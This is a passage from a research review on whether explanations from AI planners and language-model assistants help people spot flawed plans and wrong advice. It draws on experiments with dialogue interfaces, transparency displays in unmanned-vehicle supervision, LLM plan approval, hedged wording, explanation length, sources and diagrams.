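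Even so, this is some of the better evidence that explanations can help people change a plan, because the study measured people's choices as well as their opinions. But it assumed that the planning model was correct. The participants looked for the best combination of goals under rules they had no reason to doubt, which is a different skill from noticing that a rule is wrong.

*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, describes a smaller version of the study in which some users misread the conflicts. Three weren't sure whether choosing one goal ruled out all the others in a conflict or just one of them. Choosing one goal means that the others can't all be achieved together, so giving up any one of them resolves that conflict. This is hard to explain in a short sentence, so a conversation seems a natural place to clear it up.

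### Dialogue against fixed questions

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of asking questions, one using dialogue and the other using templates. In the dialogue version, people typed questions in their own words. A language model identified the type of question and the goals it was about, a conventional algorithm supplied the conflicts and corrections, and the language model then put these into ordinary English. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found the model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not measure how accurately it worded the answers. In the template version, people chose from a fixed list of question types drawn from interviews with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. The answers followed fixed sentence patterns.

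The task was another family afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals.

| | Dialogue (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions and utility | 0.33 | −0.16 |

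The difference in utility was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores puts the true difference between 1.2 points in favour of the templates and 1.8 in favour of dialogue. People took about the same time with both versions, but those who used the dialogue gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped them improve their plans and made the task easier.

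Dialogue users asked half as many questions but didn't necessarily get less information. Template users had to ask about each missing goal separately, while dialogue users could ask whether any other goals would fit and have the system check them all. Their 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 requests to the algorithm.

In the dialogue group, people who asked more questions tended to get better results (p = 0.007), but there was no significant relationship in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people who engage with the dialogue benefit from it. That may be true, but the correlation can't establish it because participants chose how much to ask. Someone more motivated or better at puzzles would probably have asked more questions and found a better combination even if the answers had been useless.

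Motivation could explain this pattern even though the template group didn't show it, because the number of questions didn't measure the same thing in both groups. A template user who asked many questions might have been stuck and clicking through every goal in turn, which could have hidden any effect of motivation. To test whether asking helps, researchers could randomly select some people and require them to ask a question before each change of plan.

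The study also couldn't test whether people would spot a faulty plan, because participants never saw the plans. The screen only listed which goals each plan achieved.

### Conversation and wrong advice

Studies of other AI systems give some reason to worry that explanations can feel more helpful than they are. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They judged each case alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answers. The advice was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often, on average, people kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

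| Explanation of the advice | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Dashboard of charts and text | 29% |
| Scripted conversation | 23% |
| Scripted conversation about the user's own reasons | 26% |
| Conversation with a language model | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the language model did so significantly more than the dashboard. People who talked to the language model were also worst at identifying which facts about an applicant most influenced the AI system. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, partly because people with explanations also tended to accept more of the good advice.

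*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people judging whether someone was attacking a drone's systems. People agreed with the AI more often with a conversational interface than with a dashboard, and they were less likely to rely on their own judgement when they should have, but they were no more accurate.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between giving people a language-model assistant and giving them a fixed set of questions and answers. The researchers deliberately trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made systematic errors, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two people studied its predictions with one of the two kinds of help and later had to pick out where the model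 went wrong. The assistant group got 34% right and the fixed group 31%, compared with 17% for guessing.

All three studies were about predictions, and plans may be different. In the loan study, the explanations supported a recommendation that the user had already received. Someone who asks a planner about an alternative is at least considering that the plan might be wrong, and the answer comes from a search through the planning model. But if that model is wrong, a fluent answer could lead the user to drop a justified objection, much as happened with the loan assistant.

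### People who don't know what to ask

The main objection to relying on questions is that many people struggle to think of any. In a pilot of their dialogue system, Fouilhé and colleagues found that lay users often had trouble forming questions, so they used the explanations less than intended and asked a narrow range of questions. Some people also avoid asking, such as a participant in Eifler and colleagues' smaller study who was "not a person who would like to ask questions". Most importantly for oversight, a person who sees nothing wrong with a plan has little reason to question it.

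In response to the pilot, Fouilhé and colleagues had a language model suggest one to three clickable questions after each new plan. In the main study, 61.7% of the dialogue group's questions came from these suggestions. Users clearly found them convenient, but still typed more than a third of their questions themselves.

However, suggestions also steer what people check. The dialogue group asked far more "can" questions than any other type. The researchers think this is because the system often suggested asking whether any other goals would fit with the current ones. That is a good question for someone trying to raise their score. The language model's instructions were to suggest questions that would help users find the best combination of goals, based on the question types the system could answer.

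None of those types prompts the parent to check whether the match really is in the evening. If the club had moved it to the morning, the system could answer every suggested question correctly according to its model, but the family would still miss the match and the parent might cancel dinner unnecessarily.

People want to ask about the rules of the planning model. When Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know, 16% of the answers were about conflicts between goals and 14% were about the model, such as whether a truck could "go back the same way it came". Explanations of goal conflicts can't answer questions like this.

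Experience outside the laboratory also suggests that users tend to ask about the model first. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers used a planner to automate drilling, users began with general questions to check that the model was correct, then asked about specific actions once they trusted it. An interface that offers only questions about specific actions would skip the first stage, when people are most likely to find a false fact.

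A planner could instead use one of its suggestions to check an assumption. It could change each uncertain fact in turn, solve the problem again to see whether the plan changes, and then ask the user about the fact that matters most. At the depot, it might ask, "This plan assumes that the bridge can't take the large truck. Is that still true?" The driver could then correct the weight limit without having to think of the question first. None of these studies tried this.

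## Do explanations help people reject a bad plan before it runs?

To help with oversight, an explanation has to make people more likely to reject bad plans without making them reject good ones. Most of the experiments on plan explanations described so far couldn't measure this, because the plans in them worked. Researchers who study how people supervise unmanned vehicles have measured it more directly, in experiments where a program recommends a plan that is sometimes wrong and people decide whether to use it.

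### Adding reasons and uncertainty to the display

These researchers vary what they call *agent transparency*, where "agent" means any software that recommends or takes actions, not just a language model. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviews the early experiments. Several of them use a scheme that US Army researchers published in 2014. It builds on the idea of *situation awareness*, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A display can accordingly show three kinds of information:

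- the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes
- its reasons for proposing that action
- what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is

Mercado and colleagues tested the scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planner recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the planner's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage, and the third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

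In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of information from outside the planner, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted. Participants received this information in messages. The table gives the rates from Bhaskara's review, with the first row calculated from the increases it reports.

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
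| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% |

People let through 19% of the bad plans with the fullest display and 45% with the basic one. Response time and workload didn't differ significantly between displays. The last step in the table is the most encouraging for oversight, because adding the uncertainties raised the rejection of bad plans by 14 percentage points and hardly changed the acceptance of good ones.

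This may have worked so well partly because the planner went wrong when it lacked a fact that the operator had. A list of what the planner took into account would let the operator see that the fact was missing, much as the depot's driver could object on hearing the old weight limit. The displayed reasons were also always accurate, which is not guaranteed when a language model writes them.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared three similar displays in a base-defense task. With the fuller displays, people performed better and had better-calibrated trust, without reporting a significantly higher workload. They also took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Taking some extra time to catch bad plans seems reasonable unless the decision is urgent.

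Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues' *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017) warns that showing uncertainty information could reduce trust and make a system seem harder to use. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove it, even though it was the part of the display that most helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject bad plans.

Adding some facts to an explanation also seems to do harm. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with help from a route planner. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the planner gave a reason for changing route, such as dense fog. The improvement disappeared when the planner also gave the age of the fog report. Wright and colleagues thought the age made the situation more ambiguous. Someone who learns that the report is an hour old, for example, still doesn't know whether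 the fog has lifted.

### When people simply agree more often

A later experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), had less reassuring results. 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, half with a basic display and half with a fuller one. A program recommended one of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Conditions such as rain changed these values. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The recommendation was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

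The fuller display showed the program's calculation as bar charts, which contained evidence of its mistakes. If the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. With this display, people accepted more of the good recommendations, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more, but they were no better at rejecting bad recommendations.

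The researchers analysed the results using *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell good plans from bad ones from how readily they accept plans in general. Let H be the share of good plans that people accept and F the share of bad plans that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

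d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling good plans from bad ones, and a lower c means that they are more inclined to accept any plan. Mercado and colleagues' averages give a d′ of about 0.8 for the basic display, 1.6 with reasons added, and 2.1 with both reasons and uncertainties. In the 2024 experiment, d′ also rose, but c fell.

A rise in d′ can be misleading for oversight because it can come entirely from accepting more good plans. Suppose people accept 40% of bad plans with or without a new display, but the display raises their acceptance of good plans from 75% to 85% (invented figures). Then d′ rises from 0.93 to 1.29, and a paper could correctly report that the display made people more accurate, even though it didn't help them reject bad plans. Studies of explanations should report the acceptance rates for good and bad plans separately.

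*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two earlier vehicle experiments in which fuller displays also made people more inclined to agree, and a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people became worse at rejecting bad advice. One possible reason is that people assume a calculation is correct because it is detailed, and don't check it. The design of the 2024 task may also have contributed. On a tenth of the missions with a good recommendation, the program made a mistake that didn't affect the choice, so people who spotted a mistake still had to work out whether it mattered.

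### Can a warning make people check?

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the program was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more of the bad recommendations but also more of the good ones. Overall, the labels didn't improve their decisions with either display.

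The uncertainty information that helped in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was of a different kind. A note that fog could affect a vehicle's speed gives the operator something to check, while a label of 60% confidence gives a reason for suspicion without showing which part of the plan to suspect. This suggests that a plan explanation should name the doubtful assumption rather than give only an overall level of confidence, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

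General advice to be careful doesn't seem to help either. In another vehicle experiment, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully, but this didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Hiding the recommendation to make people think for themselves may not lead to better decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people decided more slowly and less accurately without a recommendation. They seemed to examine the extra information more closely, but that information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

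How often people expect errors may matter more. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the researchers told participants before each set of missions how reliable the program would be. The fuller display helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable program but not from the more reliable one. The researchers suggest that people may not have examined the display closely when they expected the program to be right. If so, explanations may help less as planners improve, because people will have less reason to read them critically.

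### How far the vehicle results extend

The wider evidence on transparency is mixed. According to the paper on the 2024 experiment, earlier reviews show that transparency can help people use automated advice more accurately without increasing their workload or decision time. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and couldn't conclude that transparency improves performance on average. It may still help with some displays and tasks, because an average across different ones can hide those benefits.

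Most participants in the 2024 experiment were about 20 years old and had no professional experience of the task, but there is some evidence from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret displays from a collision-avoidance system for ships. A navigator could interpret a display correctly and still fail to reject a bad plan. A dissertation on the same kind of system, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload.

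*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments in industrial plant control. In two of them, transparency helped operators supervise automation that controlled individual components. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures, and the benefits did not appear. This is worrying for anyone explaining plans, because a plan is much closer to a procedure than to the control of one component.

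### One plan that looks right

The vehicle experiments gave people two plans to choose between. Someone using a language-model agent often gets a single plan and has to decide whether it is good enough. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this situation with 248 people recruited online. It shares two authors with the loan study described earlier. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. It wrote plans in steps nested up to three levels deep and carried them out in a simulation.

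The experiment had a 2 × 2 design with 60 to 64 people in each group. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could approve or override each action while the agent worked. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither.

All participants worked through the same six tasks. One task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first step was to log in, and its second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase and the sale listed underneath. But the agent could turn each main step into only one action, as participants had learned in a tutorial, so it would buy the euros and never sell the dollars. To fix the plan, participants had to split the second step in two.

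He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that scored 5, the top quality score, or distrusted one that scored lower. The table gives the range across the four groups.

| Task | State of the original plan | Calibrated answers | Average quality, unedited | Average quality, after editing |
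|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step to find the full card number | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | Unneeded final step | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm | Sound | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | Sound | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

The two groups that couldn't edit saw identical plans, so their answers are the easiest to interpret. On average across the tasks, they trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones, 87% of the time. People's self-rated experience with language models had almost no correlation with how well they judged the plans (r = 0.05).

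The scoring exaggerates some of the failures. The credit card plan was missing a step, but when the agent carried it out without human control, the outcome was correct 78% of the time. It was therefore reasonable to trust that plan to produce a correct outcome, yet people who did so counted as miscalibrated. By contrast, the plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people who trusted the plan counted as calibrated even though the outcome was nearly always wrong.

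Scoring trust against outcomes instead would not much improve the overall result, however. For the group with no control, a rough calculation that treats trust and outcome as unrelated within each task gives an average of about 53%, compared with 51% under the original scoring. The scoring problem also doesn't arise in the currency task, where the outcome without editing was always wrong, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the plan.

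He et al. suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because the text was clear, logically arranged and covered most of what the task required. One participant reported leaving the default plans mostly unchanged because "they looked fine". Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because every participant saw the plans as nested steps, with no other layout for comparison. The plans also listed the agent's actions without giving reasons for them, so the results don't show whether reasons would have helped.

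The model's age limits what the experiment can show about current agents. A 2026 model would probably not combine two currency transactions in a way that loses one of them. The findings about readers may hold for longer, because better models presumably write plans that look at least as convincing. If those plans also have rarer and subtler flaws, readers could find them harder to spot than they did here, but this would need to be tested with current agents.

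### Explanations that included the verdict

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, compared plans from the language model GPT-4o with plans from the classical planner Fast Downward. The plans were for a robot with two grippers that had to move balls between rooms. Thirty people recruited online judged whether the plans were correct. Each person judged two plans for each of four versions of the system. All the classical planner's plans were correct, and half of the language model's were.

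| Version | When people judged the plan | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | Before learning whether it was correct | 88% |
| Language model | Before learning whether it was correct | 76% |
| Language model with explanation | After reading the explanation | 88% |
| Language model with revision | After seeing a revised plan | 69% |

Explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 88% (p = 0.02). But the researchers had written the explanations by hand, and each one told the reader whether the plan was correct. For a bad plan, it also gave the reason, such as a ball that the robot had failed to move. In the version without explanations, people had to judge before they learned the answer. The comparison therefore shows that people do better when they are told the answer, and it is weak evidence that explanations help them find errors. More surprisingly, about one in eight judgements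 was still wrong even with explanations.

A program could give a verdict like this for any plan that comes with a planning model, by checking whether each action's conditions are met and whether the last action reaches the goal. That would take less effort than having a person check every step, but people would still have to find any false facts in the planning model.

The explanations made no significant difference to trust. But half of them described a plan as wrong, so trust could have become better calibrated without any change in the average. The study's trust results don't separate correct plans from wrong ones, so they can't show whether this happened.

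Correctness affected trust much more. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their trust in the classical planner at 5.68 before learning whether its plans were correct and 6.27 afterwards. They rated the language model without explanations at 3.97 before and 3.85 afterwards. Accuracy is harder to compare between these two versions, because someone who accepted every plan would score 100% with the classical planner and 50% with the language model. People scored 76% with the language model, well above that 50%, so they could find many errors without any explanation.

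### Why the results differ

People's ability to catch bad plans varied widely across these experiments. Mercado and colleagues' participants rejected 81% of bad plans with the fullest display, while some groups in He and colleagues' experiment distrusted fewer than one in ten flawed plans on the TV task. Part of the gap comes from the measures. Mercado and colleagues' participants decided what to do by choosing a plan, whereas He and colleagues' participants gave an opinion on whether they trusted one, and a person may trust a plan overall while doubting a step.

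The participants also differed in what they could check the plan against. In the vehicle experiments, they had a second plan, and in Mercado and colleagues' experiment they also had messages with facts that the planner lacked. Chen and colleagues' participants could see where each ball started and where it had to end up, so they could follow the robot's moves and look for a ball in the wrong room. The user who wanted to exchange currency had only the request and a plan that mentioned both transactions. To find the flaw, the user had to remember a rule about how this agent turned steps into actions, which most people would have no reason to think about.

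Training is another likely cause. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, participants watched a 20-minute presentation and completed 20 practice missions without the program's help. They then received feedback after every mission and knew that the program was only "reasonably reliable". In contrast, participants in the study by He and colleagues had a tutorial with one simple example and did each task once. A person who has planned similar missions knows what a good plan looks like, and feedback can reveal which kinds of mistake the program makes.

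Rejecting a plan also takes more effort in some designs than in others. An operator who rejects Plan A gets Plan B with a single click, but someone who doubts an agent's plan for a trip has to rewrite it, override it or do the work without the agent. People may be more likely to overlook a problem if noticing it means extra work.

None of these experiments varied all these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. Results from operators choosing between two plans shouldn't reassure a company whose customers see one plan and a button to approve it. Showing customers a genuine alternative or giving them a few practice plans with known errors could help. Both would be fairly easy to test with a language-model agent.

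### Finding an error and repairing it

In the vehicle experiments, Plan B was correct whenever Plan A was wrong, so anyone who noticed an error could also correct it, but real plans rarely come with a correct replacement.

In He and colleagues' currency task, people who noticed the error couldn't always fix it. One group could control the agent's actions but not edit its plan. They might have noticed that the agent had bought euros without selling any dollars, but although they could override an action, they couldn't add the missing one. Nobody in that group got a correct outcome. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for each group.

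| Task | Neither | Control during execution | Editing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing significantly improved the currency plan and its outcomes, but about nine in ten people who could edit still ended up with the wrong result. Editing also lowered the average quality of all three sound plans and of the TV repair plan, which only needed its last step removed. The alarm plan's lower quality led to significantly fewer correct outcomes. People who could edit found planning more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and they were less confident in the plans. Their lower confidence didn't make their trust better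 calibrated, as it would have if it had applied mainly to the flawed plans.

The group that could only edit had the lowest average, and the group that could do both had the highest, although the differences between the averages weren't significant. This pattern would make sense if people need to see what their edits do. Someone who deletes a necessary step has a chance to fix the damage if the agent then proposes a strange action and waits for approval. (Finding errors after an agent has finished is a different task, which a later section covers.)

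Whether editing is worthwhile also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Let p be the share of plans that are flawed, g the average gain from editing a flawed plan and h the average harm from editing a sound one. Editing improves outcomes overall if:

p × g > (1 − p) × h

Among people who could control execution, those who could also edit the plan had 8.7 percentage points more correct outcomes on flawed plans and 3 points fewer on sound ones. At these rates, editing helps overall only if more than about 26% of plans are flawed. If 5% were flawed, editing would reduce correct outcomes by about 2.4 points. Most of the underlying differences could be due to chance, so the threshold is only an illustration. But as planners improve, an edit is more likely to change a plan that was already right.

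People can also ask the planner to repair the plan. In the version of Chen and colleagues' study that allowed revision, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the language model rewrote everything from there. Only half of the revised plans were correct. People judged 69% of them correctly, compared with 76% of unrevised plans, and their trust afterwards was 4.45, compared with 3.85. Neither difference was significant, so both may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner had corrected itself and so checked the new plan less carefully.

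The calibration measure used by He and colleagues can't distinguish finding an error from repairing it. In the groups that could edit the plan, people counted as calibrated if they split the currency step and then trusted the plan, or if they left the step alone and distrusted the plan. Those who split the step had found and repaired the error. Those who left it alone may have recognised the error without knowing how to fix it, or may simply have distrusted the agent.

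A better test would ask people to accept or reject the plan, then to point to the faulty step and say what is wrong with it, and then let them edit. Suppose that 60% of people notice that something is wrong, 70% of those can identify the step, and half of those can repair it (invented figures). Only 21% would end up with a good plan, but 60% could keep the bad one from running if they were able to stop it and ask for help. Such a result would be a reason for interfaces to make stopping a plan easier than rewriting it.

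## Do length, tone and layout change what readers believe and check?

He and colleagues couldn't test whether clear, orderly text had made people trust flawed plans, but other researchers have varied the length, tone or layout of explanations. Only one of the experiments below used plans, while the rest used answers to factual questions, predictions or suggestions for everyday actions. A reader can follow a plan step by step but usually has no way to work out an obscure fact, so these results probably apply best to the parts of a plan that readers have to take on trust, such as a robot's success rate.

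### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied an explanation's length separately from its expressed confidence. They showed 179 people language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

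People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

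Readers apparently took detail as a sign of correctness, perhaps because most had no expertise in the subjects and little else to judge by. When they overruled a model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people who saw a wrong answer from a language model were most likely to answer correctly themselves when its response was of medium length. Their estimated chance of doing so was 54%, compared with 25% for short responses and 31% for long ones. One possible reason is that a short response gives readers little to find fault with, while a long one makes the fault harder to spot. If the same is true of plans, COMPASS's choice between "long" and "short" may leave out the most useful length.

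Length can only help people who read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then predicted again. The system was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a text.

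In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention test didn't follow it. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because it contradicted the data. But the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, and people generally spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. Someone checking a plan that looks reasonable at first may likewise stop reading before the sentence that reveals its flaw.

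The text explanations took the longest to read, and they persuaded people even when the system was wrong. Among people without AI experience who disagreed with the system, those who read a text explanation switched to the system's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Across all groups, final accuracy was 72%, about what people would have scored by copying the system every time.

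### Tone

Most of the experiments on tone concern how confident an answer sounds. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The answers were otherwise identical.

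| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |

First-person hedges significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller, non-significant effect. The gains came from questions the AI got wrong, but people who saw first-person hedges still did worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

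Hedges also lowered accuracy on right answers. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within the same group, an impersonal hedge raised accuracy on wrong answers from 33% to 48% but lowered it on right answers from 95% to 83%. A first-person hedge raised accuracy on wrong answers from 44% to 52% and lowered it on right answers by only about three points.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so readers couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges probably worked by making people check more. With first-person hedges, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of answers, up from 23%. This may also explain why confidence labels didn't help the students in the 2024 vehicle experiment, who had 25 seconds and no other source to consult.

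Hedges should work better if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings people had given when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a plan, this would mean expressing doubt about the success rate based on three old jobs, not about every number.

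Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Telling a language model to sound confident could therefore make people more likely to accept its plan, even if the plan is no better.

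Hedging also makes people less willing to use a system. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

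*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines how a chatbot's warmth and its users' characteristics affect whether people check its answers. People who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. So if a friendly tone raises trust in a planner, it could help people judge sound plans but make them worse at judging flawed ones. None of this shows what happens when a system like COMPASS switches from technical to casual wording, because a casual sentence can be as confident as a technical one.

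### Sources and contradictions

Some features that look like style also change what a reader can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people twelve obscure factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources.

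| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When people got both, the two effects on wrong answers nearly cancelled out. (People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

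Explanations also reduced people's interest in asking more. When a correct answer had no sources and no explanation, 71% of responses indicated that the person would probably ask a follow-up question. Adding an explanation lowered this to 28%. If a planner relies on dialogue to learn what its users know, a satisfying first explanation could end the conversation before anyone raises an objection.

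Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of South America as about 430 million. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time and the consistent ones 83% of the time. With only three examples, something else about those questions could explain the difference. But it makes sense that people would catch this kind of error, because they can find it without looking anything up.

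Readers are less likely to catch errors that require following a link. In the 2025 experiment, people clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. Readers may also overstate how much they check. In the 2024 experiment, people reported basing 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but the researchers recorded clicks in only 31% to 35% of cases. Some people may have counted reading the titles of the links. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which studies how the granularity of stated uncertainty affects checking, uses both self-reports and behavior logs, and studies of plan explanations should too.

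### Layout

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues' *VizXP* (2022) is the one experiment here on plans. It compared pictures with text as ways to present the kind of corrections that model reconciliation produces. Participants planned the delivery of a package between two cities by truck and plane, but the researchers had given them false information. Some had the wrong starting point for the package, and others didn't know that planes can fly only between certain hubs.

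People whose plans fitted the false information then received a correction. One group read it as text. The other also saw a map of the vehicles and the package, and a diagram of the conditions for each action, with the errors highlighted. Both groups answered seven questions about the correction and tried to repair their plans. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| | Pictures and text (87 people) | Text only (83 people) |
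|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 |
| Repaired the plan, everyone | 70% | 63% |
| Repaired the plan, computer science background | 80% | 59% |
| Repaired the plan, no such background | 65% | 67% |

The pictures significantly improved comprehension (p = 0.02), but the difference in repairs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Kumar and colleagues expect the difference in repairs to be significant in a larger study, which assumes it would stay the same size.

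The diagrams' whole advantage in repairs came from people with a computer science background, which is surprising because designers often think of pictures as help for beginners. The researchers suggest that these people were more used to diagrams resembling graphs. They also suspect that some of the others passed the first task by trial and error, without properly understanding it. The groups are small, and the gap among computer scientists falls just short of significance on a rough calculation (p ≈ 0.06), so the result doesn't justify assigning diagrams to experts. But it is another reason to doubt that a profile can predict which layout a reader needs.

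Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still failed to repair their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors. Another possible reason is that understanding a correction and rebuilding a plan are different skills, as the currency task suggested. Because the planner was always right and the user always wrong, the experiment couldn't test whether pictures help people catch a planner's mistakes.

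Charts don't always help people judge a suggestion. In the dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, people with AI experience who saw a bar chart switched to the system's suggestion 59% of the time when it was wrong and 53% when it was right, which gives no sign that the chart helped them recognise bad suggestions. Comparisons between formats in this study are unreliable, because the people who saw bar charts and texts used a different version of the AI system from those who saw highlights or nothing. This problem doesn't affect the two figures above, since both come from people who saw bar charts.

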